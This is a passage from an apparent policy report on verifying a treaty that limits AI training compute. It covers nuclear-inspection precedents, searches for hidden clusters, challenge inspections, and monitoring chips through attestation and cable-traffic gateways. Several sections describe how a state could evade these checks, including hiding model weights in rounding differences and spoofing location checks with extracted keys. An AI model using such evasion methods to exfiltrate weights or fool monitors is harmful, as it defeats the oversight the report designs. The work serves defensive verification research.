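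The fuel in North Korea's reactor could still have settled much of the dispute. Inspectors wanted to set aside certain rods during refuelling and later measure them to learn whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or whether somebody had removed an earlier one. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without allowing this, and within weeks the opportunity was gone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the loss as irreversible. A decade after the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*, the agency still could not verify that it was correct and complete. Inspectors took only about two months to find signs that the declaration was false, but they never established how much was missing.

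### South Africa's account of its enrichment

South Africa accepted full inspections in September 1991, after years of enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, and a remainder with less. The process destroys no uranium-235, so the amount that enters a plant must equal the total in the product, the remainder and any losses. Inspectors calculated this balance for the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989.

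The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. The country then added accounting records, data on the plant's electricity consumption since 1980 and figures for imported material. Some records dated from the mid-1970s, although the rules required states to keep them for only five years. Inspectors checked randomly chosen records for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated.

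The uranium balance did not add up at first. Managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had taken much less care with the depleted uranium, which was worth little. The inspectors found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. However, they could not examine the shipping documents for some imported uranium because South Africa wanted to keep its suppliers' names confidential.

Over the following year, inspectors made four more visits and went through many thousands of records, which greatly reduced the discrepancy. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and found this consistent with the declared amount. The IAEA reports that by September 1993 it had carried out 22 missions in the country, with more than 150 inspections of individual sites. It was still working on a smaller problem at a second plant.

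In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them. Before accepting inspections, it had melted down their highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian stock. Its declared inventory was therefore accurate for this material, but nobody had told the inspectors what the uranium had been used for. The inspectors had also visited the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, and found no evidence of testing.

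After the announcement, inspectors compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with their construction logs, and the numbers matched. They could not check everything this way, because South Africa had no records of dismantling its first device or of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, had confirmed by early 2016 that this declared stock was destroyed.

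The OPCW had much more trouble with what Syria had left out. In 2014 it set up a team to examine gaps in the declaration, using interviews, documents and chemical samples. Syria amended its declaration many times, adding sites and activities. By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. In some cases, inspectors had found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared. In others, Syria claimed to have used up or destroyed weapons before it joined the convention, but its records were not good enough to prove it.

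### How far the precedents apply to chips

Inspectors could reconstruct South Africa's past production largely because the plant had kept several kinds of records for different purposes. To hide a large amount of uranium, a forger would have had to change the accounts, operating logs and electricity figures consistently. The government also wanted inspectors to believe it, so it let them see almost everything they asked for. In North Korea, samples contradicted the declaration, but inspectors had no access to the fuel and waste, so they could not work out how much was missing.

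Chips offer nothing comparable to those samples. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a chip whether it had spent two years training a banned model or running a chatbot, and chips leave no residue in a building after their owner removes them. An audit of chips would therefore depend more heavily on records that nobody has altered or thrown away.

But chips are easier to count than uranium, a bulk material that inspectors have to weigh and analyse, with some error in each measurement. Chips are separate objects, most of them with serial numbers, so inspectors can identify which ones are missing. Baker also points out that uranium and the equipment to process it come from many more places than high-end chips do. For chips made by foreign companies, an auditor may get closer to a complete account than the IAEA did in South Africa.

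For chips that a state makes itself, inspectors would have to estimate a factory's past output. They would multiply the number of silicon wafers processed by the number of dies on each wafer and by the yield, which is the share of dies that worked. The yield can change considerably as a factory gains experience, and the factory's operators know it better than anyone else. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in four months would take about 10,000 H100s, or about 13,000 of Huawei's main AI chips going by rated performance. That is 1.6% of the 800,000 AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025, so inspectors would need to know the yield at least that precisely to rule out a hidden stock of that size. For 10^24 FLOP, the share is 0.016%, which no estimate of factory output could realistically detect.

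Like Syria, a company could also make unproven claims of earlier destruction, saying that its missing chips had broken and that it had scrapped them before the agreement. Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. If its customers made this claim for 1% of them, it would cover 40,000 chips, four times as many as a four-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. The parties could refuse to accept such claims without documents, or accept them only up to the normal failure rate for each chip model. Either rule would sometimes penalise honest owners who had kept poor records.

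Governments could reduce this problem now, without a treaty, by requiring companies to keep their records of chip sales, repairs and disposal. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so a company that keeps its records for only five years, as the IAEA's rules required of South Africa, may already have discarded the earliest ones.

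## Searching for clusters that were not declared

Sales records can lead inspectors to the last known owner of a missing chip, but sometimes that owner will be a smuggler or a company that has closed. Inspectors then have to search for the chips directly. A cluster in use draws electricity, gives off heat and needs staff, any of which can reveal it. All three are harder to notice in smaller clusters.

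### Satellite and aerial images

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. In satellite images, this equipment is mainly what distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what it looks like at three sizes. The worldwide counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

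| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two counts |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

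A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

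Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts. They rely on Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognises data centres. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and they assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. They think inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

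Aircraft and drones can photograph a building in much finer detail and from the side, but they still show only its exterior. They also need access to the country's airspace, which a state hiding a cluster would probably refuse.

Thermal images can show whether a building is giving off heat, which could help inspectors tell a working data centre from an empty warehouse. They would help less if the owner put the chips in a factory that is hot anyway. SatVu, which sells such images, claims a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night and says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to work best when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American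 Scientists, likewise recommends using such images alongside other methods.

Public researchers have made quick progress with sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI covered 13 sites in late 2025 and 75 by early August 2026. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local laws differ on how much construction information is public. A covert project would also leave few building permits or announcements.

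### Electricity records and visits to factories

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than at night, while a data centre uses roughly the same amount all the time. Inspectors with access to utility records could search for this pattern, but they would also find cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills and chip factories. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Electricity records can therefore produce a list of candidate sites, but somebody has to visit them.

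Such visits are practical for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. They would also check desalination plants and other buildings that use very large amounts of electricity. One visit to each site would be enough, because a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. Owners would also struggle to hide the power supply, because even public satellite images show the transmission lines that lead to smelters. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites would show the digging.

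A list of all sites that draw at least 100 kilowatts would include millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors could not visit them all, and they could not tell from the electricity data which to visit first.

A violator can avoid utility records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that. Gas turbines or diesel generators could power a smaller site, though they need fuel deliveries and give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten say private power plants at data centres may become normal, which would make one at an undeclared site less suspicious.

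Underground sites require other tools, such as sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans, noise, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. These sensors work only from nearby, so they can help to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data centre from other construction, and an owner can dampen the vibration. Intercepting communications helps little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

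### Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers

Even if a cluster is too small to show up in images or electricity records, the people involved in building and running it know about it, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers. Baker and colleagues add that the records of companies supplying the many specialised components other than chips could reveal a site that is missing from the register.

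Inspectors could interview such people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but few people would admit to a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials. Polygraph tests would not solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they reliably identify liars, though the CIA requires its staff to take them.

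Intelligence agencies can look for covert projects without anyone's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments for chip rentals or unusual hiring. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only their chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint.

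Whistleblowers may be the best source for projects with tight security. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, but no reward. They considered one and noted that a state might see it as paying its citizens to defect. There are precedents for asylum. In 1992, for example, the United States created up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked on weapons and other advanced technology.

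One clause in the draft works against this by requiring the treaty's technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Elsewhere the draft forbids unauthorised disclosure of a whistleblower's identity, but a report on a secret Chinese cluster could still reach Beijing with enough detail to show who wrote it. Intelligence agencies would hesitate to share tips for the same reason. The draft would need an exception denying each state access to reports about itself.

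### Challenge inspections

Every method so far ends with a suspicion, and somebody has to enter the building to confirm it. The draft treaty allows a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to an undeclared site, when there is credible information about prohibited activity. The rules are as follows:

- The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China.
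- The state must then grant access within 24 hours. Until then, others may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors.
- Each state receives at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council agrees to change the limit.

The consensus rule lets either government block the inspection of its own sites, which are the ones the other side most wants to see. A government could also use the rule to shield an ally. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Scher notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection, so a right to inspect does not guarantee that governments will use it.

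A veto would make the other side more suspicious. But other governments could not treat it as proof of a violation, because a state can have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of a military base. North Korea gave that reason for closing its waste sites to inspectors. The drafters may have accepted the veto because neither government would sign without it. They could limit the damage by giving each government a yearly quota of inspections that need no approval. New START had such a quota, of 18 on-site inspections a year, but only at declared sites.

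The timing also helps the suspect. The 24 hours start when the Council decides, and the article sets no deadline for that decision. If the suspect is one of the two members, it learns of the request immediately. Nobody could empty a hall of 10,000 chips unnoticed in a day or two, but 100 H100s fit in 13 servers, which a few people could load onto a lorry before anyone was watching the gate.

Twenty visits a year are enough to check good tips but not to search without them. If one of 1,000 candidate sites held a hidden cluster, inspectors who picked 20 sites at random would have a 2% chance of picking that one. MIRI has since suggested that the two governments could also carry out random inspections, but this conflicts with the draft's requirement of credible information.

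### The smallest cluster each method can find

Scher and colleagues rated the methods for clusters of 16, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, once for officials searching their own country and once for foreign inspectors. The table leaves out declarations, sales records and payments to owners.

| Method | Officials in their own country | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 | Same |
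| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 | Very useful from 10,000 |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Same |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
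| Sting operations | Very useful at 16 and 100 | Not useful |
| Location tracking by chip software | Somewhat useful at 16 and 100 | Same |

These ratings are judgements and are not based on measurements. Inspections score well at 100 chips only because inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once they are inside, but something else has to lead them to the site. Location tracking depends on owners installing a software update, which a violator would not do. To find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, inspectors would therefore have to rely on records and people.

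This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that detection becomes intractable as the threshold falls. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the number a violator needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in four months. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 100, too few for satellites to find reliably. A violator willing to take two years could reach even 10^26 FLOP with about 1,600, which is also below the limit.

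Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are even harder to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of fewer than about eight H100s. These are too small for a training run that any current proposal would prohibit, but about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed no more computing power than about eight H100s provide. A ban on research into better algorithms therefore could not rely on finding the chips.

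One recent estimate is much more optimistic about the total. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because they could use customer records and most chips are in enormous data centres. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would still be about 300,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in under four days. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection.

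### Whether one search is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that one search is enough once production is under control, but this is true only if the search finds every chip. Any chips it missed would remain available to their owner for years.

An owner can evade most of the methods above by leaving the chips switched off in a warehouse. Stored chips draw no power, give off no heat and need no technicians, so a search in the first year would find them only through records or informants. If the owner installed them in the fourth year, these signs would appear, but a verifier that had stopped looking would miss them.

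Chips also fail more slowly than algorithms improve. Suppose that a state hides 10,000 H100s, that 5% of them fail each year, and that algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year, the slow rate that Rahman assumed under a treaty. After five years about 7,700 chips still work, and they can train a model that would have taken about 59,000 chips at the start. A third of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out even this slow progress.

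Control of production makes the search easier over time, because a violator cannot replace any cluster that inspectors find. But the search has to continue for as long as the hidden chips could work. In Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would keep using satellites, site visits and interviews after the first two years, mainly to look for secret state projects.

### Many small sites linked over the internet

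A violator could also divide its chips into groups below the reporting limit and link them over the internet. The draft treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have to prove the connection. MIRI notes in its article on distributed training that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an operation spread across tens of thousands of sites would go undetected. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any technician could report it. Inspectors might also find evidence at one site that led them to the others, although the violator could disguise its internet traffic.

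How strong this argument is depends on the number of sites, which Rahman's results make it possible to estimate. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance of exposure during the run and that the sites are independent of each other. Then:

chance that at least one site is exposed = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^number of sites

| FLOP to reach | Sites with 16 H100-equivalents | Chance that at least one is exposed |
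|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 3% |
| 10^26 | about 4,700 | 99% |

MIRI's argument is convincing for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty could be done in two rooms in different towns, so the number of sites would not help inspectors find it.

Unlike a single data centre, linked sites must exchange data over public networks, and a site that uses its whole connection day and night for months looks unusual to its internet provider. Providers could flag such customers, but the list would be long because so many people run servers, back up data or stream video.

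### Underwater data centres

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would struggle to find data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines how realistic this is for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sealed underwater data centres exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150–200 megawatts, and Teague and colleagues think this would require 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater makes cooling easy.

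Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a hidden cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in. They could not do this inside a sealed capsule, so the operator would need many spare chips and connections. Teague and colleagues think only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would attempt it.

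Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. To estimate the rise in water temperature, Teague and colleagues divided the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

If a 200-megawatt cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second limits the warming of the water to 0.3 °C. That is within the normal variation of sea surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the same kind of cluster would warm the water by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, so the operator would have to avoid sheltered water.

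Listening for transformers works slightly better. They hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which a floating microphone could pick up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. In most cases the microphone would have to be inside the state's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would have to confirm any find with a sonar vehicle, which an alert coastguard would notice.

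Construction is much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues assume that a similar number of shipyards could build the capsules. Satellites can be used to monitor the yards and track the ships, even when their transponders are off. But this fails if the state finished construction before monitoring began, which is possible with chips that already exist. The best chance of noticing the site would then be during repairs.

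Teague and colleagues consider it much harder to cheat with an underwater site than with a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Their reasons apply less to small clusters. A thousand H100s would fit in a single capsule, and at Meta's rate of interruptions, training would stop only about six times during the 12 days needed for 10^24 FLOP. A violator would still have little reason to put such a cluster under the sea, since one that size is already hard to recognise on land.

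### Combining the methods

No single method is reliable, but several together may be. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a site is the product of their miss rates. For example, if satellite images, electricity records and human sources each missed 30% of hidden sites, together they would miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

The figure changes completely if the same precautions defeat all three. Suppose that one hidden site in five is inside a mountain on a military base, with its own reactor and carefully vetted staff, and that none of the methods can find it. Each method still misses 30% of all sites, so it must miss 12.5% of the other four fifths. The chance that all three miss a site is then:

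0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^3 = 0.2016, or about 20%

This miss rate is more than seven times the first result, although each method performs equally well on its own in both cases. Adding a fourth method that failed on the same sites would barely lower it. If the failures were independent, a fourth method would cut the miss rate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

The example still overstates the inspectors' chances, because it treats the secure site as a matter of luck. A government that intends to cheat will choose the site that defeats as many methods as possible. An owner who builds underground is also likely to have a private power supply, so satellite images and electricity records could both miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten call these two methods independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power, but their reasoning applies mainly to careless owners.

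Inspectors gain most from combining methods that fail for different reasons. Sales records miss smuggled chips, satellites miss small or well-hidden sites, and whistleblowing fails when staff are loyal or afraid. A violator can evade all three methods, but it has to solve a separate problem for each, and smuggling brings in outsiders who might talk.

### Deterrence and the short run

A violator has to keep its cluster hidden the whole time, because inspectors need to find it only once. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that even the possibility of a whistleblower discourages cheating. Their proposed treaty would let states respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

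The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be caught. If it has a 10% chance of exposure each month, it has a 47% chance of being caught within six months and a 92% chance within two years. On these assumptions, a violator with 16 H100s, who needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, would probably be caught before finishing, although the monthly chance of exposure might well be lower than 10% for such a small project.

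With 1,000 H100s, the violator needs only 12 days, and the chance of exposure in that time is about 4%. It keeps the finished model even if somebody finds the chips later, because staff can copy the model elsewhere within hours. A government that weighed the odds would be deterred only if the punishment would hurt it about 25 times as much as the model would help it. If it believed the model would give it a decisive military advantage, perhaps no realistic punishment would be enough.

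The violator risks exposure before and after the training run as well as during it. They have to keep the chips off the register, prepare the site and test the software beforehand, and the people involved will know about it for the rest of their lives. At a 10% chance of exposure each month, a year of preparation would raise the total chance to 72%. This favours an attempt soon after the agreement begins, when inspectors have the least information.

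Even a prompt tip may come too late to stop a smaller training run. Under the draft treaty's dispute procedure, a state has five days to answer a complaint. If the Council then orders an inspection immediately, inspectors could wait another day to get in. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP several times over, and 1,000 could get halfway there. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes almost four months, so the same tip would leave the other side time to act.

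## Monitoring declared chips that lack governance hardware

After inspectors confirm that a declared chip is where it should be, they still need to know how its owner uses it. Many chips in service already have security features that could help, but only against some owners.

### What chips in service can prove

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or limiting AI chips and found Nvidia's H100 the most relevant of the current chips. Besides proving its identity with its private key, an H100 can show which firmware it runs, firmware being the low-level software that controls a chip. Engineers call this attestation, and it works as follows:

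1. When the chip starts, it checks that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature.
2. On request, the chip produces a signed report on its own state.
3. A protected part of the server's main processor checks the report.

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware, but not what the chip has computed or how many FLOP it has performed.

The H100 also offers confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the owner of the machine. In principle, a developer could train a model inside this protected area and have the chip certify the total FLOP without revealing the model. However, Ansari reports that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. The company had indicated that a later generation would. A single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so certifying one chip's work would do little to verify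 a training limit.

H100s also have counters that record FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile owner. Outside the chip, a cloud company's own records can help. Programs that used power consumption, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an owner who disguises the work.

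### Checking a chip's location

A firmware update could let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

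Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer 4 milliseconds after sending its query, the chip is within 600 kilometres, or within 400 if the signal went through fibre. It can't be in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow answer could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. Each extra millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign, adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. Answers to several landmarks narrow down the area where the chip can be.

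Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, think a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could detect that a declared chip no longer responds from the right region, but it could not distinguish between two buildings in the same city, so an owner could move chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one nearby without changing the result.

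### Smugglers and states

Firmware could also make a chip depend on a licence that its manufacturer or a regulator renews regularly. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends early versions of this for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance.

A firmware update may be enough to stop smugglers. Their customers want thousands of working chips, so a smuggler would need to break into each chip or find a flaw that works on all of them. A smuggler could also keep the old firmware, so the update has to be installed before the chip goes missing. For declared chips, inspectors could watch the owner install it.

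A state has laboratories, time and physical access to its chips. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand such an attacker. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, says that firmware locks are the fastest to deploy but have a single point of failure that sophisticated physical attacks could target. If a state extracted the private keys from its chips, a computer beside the landmark could answer location checks for chips that were somewhere else. Such features are hard to secure. For example, researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an older system for protecting code from a machine's owner.

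CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves marks that occasional inspections would find. Chips already in service have no such protection, and a state could have opened one and extracted its key before the agreement began.

As with the keys, each government would have to trust the other country's chipmakers. Either government might refuse to install software that lets a foreign company switch off its chips.

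### Options for existing chips

The table compares ways to monitor or restrict chips that are already in service.

| Option | Cost | Readiness | Who has to trust what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks through firmware | Under $1 million for the landmarks | Needs engineering but no new research | The verifier trusts the chipmaker and the key in the chip |
| Moving chips into inspected sites | Transport, building space and guards | Possible now | Each side trusts its own inspectors and cameras |
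| Recording traffic on cables | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost at its edge, up to 1.5% inside | Components are on sale, but nobody has tested a complete system | Each side trusts its own processors, and both inspect the optical parts |
| Limiting bandwidth between servers | No published estimate | External limits need engineering | The verifier trusts its inspections of cables and switches |
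| Guarantee processors | No published estimate | Designs only | Both sides trust the same type of processor |
| Switching chips off under seal | Lost income | Possible now | The verifier trusts its seals and visits |

These options cover only declared chips, because the owner of a hidden cluster will not install new firmware, connect a recording device or invite inspectors to seal the servers. Better monitoring of declared chips would also give a violator more reason to use undeclared ones.

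### Moving chips into inspected sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make up for missing governance hardware by gathering chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would check their serial numbers before and after each move.

Guarding many small sites would cost too much. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, or $500,000 a year if each costs $100,000. That would have bought 16 H100s in 2025. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the same guard would cost less than 0.2% of the chips' price each year.

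Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspection also doesn't show what the chips are computing. Although the largest data centres are already centralised, outsiders cannot tell which models their owners train there. Inspectors could read the operators' code and records, but companies would object to showing these to a foreign government and could falsify them.

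Centralising the chips mainly makes the other options easier. Every device that inspectors add to a data centre needs protection against tampering, and a few large buildings need fewer guards and devices than thousands of small rooms. But an owner's confidential work would run in a building that somebody else controls, while foreign inspectors watch.

### Recording traffic on a data centre's cables

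Inspectors could leave the chips alone and watch the cables instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by an Oxford research group, designed a gateway that records everything entering and leaving a data centre without revealing it to the verifier. It would work as follows:

1. Inspectors confirm that the chips can communicate with the outside world only through the gateway.
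2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, and sends packets out at fixed times so that their timing carries no information.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and from which nobody can work backwards to the data.
4. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data.
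5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that it gives the same result.

An operator that cannot supply the data fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different result, the operator may have lied about what it ran, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that treating every fault as cheating would quickly wreck an agreement. Operators could also falsely report faults to hide violations, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating reported faults.

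#### Who has to trust which parts

The design does not need a processor that both governments trust. Cankaya recommends that each side distrust any processor its own country did not make and assemble, even after inspecting it. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

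Both sides would instead inspect a few optical parts. A fibre splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass, sends the same light down two paths. This lets the operator see every hash the verifier receives, recalculate it and confirm that nothing else has left the building. To generate the random numbers in the packets, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result to hide a message.

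Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the room only if their results matched. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, could eventually replace the room, but they are still slow. In one experiment, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100. Three hundred such checks would take that chip almost three days.

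#### What an operator could still smuggle out

AI models give slightly different answers when the same calculation runs in a different order, because computers round decimal numbers at each step. A verifier who tolerates these differences lets the operator hide messages in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

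Repeating the original calculation exactly would close most of this gap. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, but he describes the program as a proof of concept not optimised for speed. The operator would also have to record details such as software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

Data could bypass the cables, for example by radio or through power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that metal enclosures, filters, jammers and inspections could probably limit such leaks to a few kilobits a second. Smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years at 5 kilobits a second, compared with about four hours at 40 megabits a second.

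MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or roughly 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and destructive inspections. Each inspection could cost tens of millions of dollars if inspectors took apart ten racks. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype of the whole defence.

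#### Cost and tests

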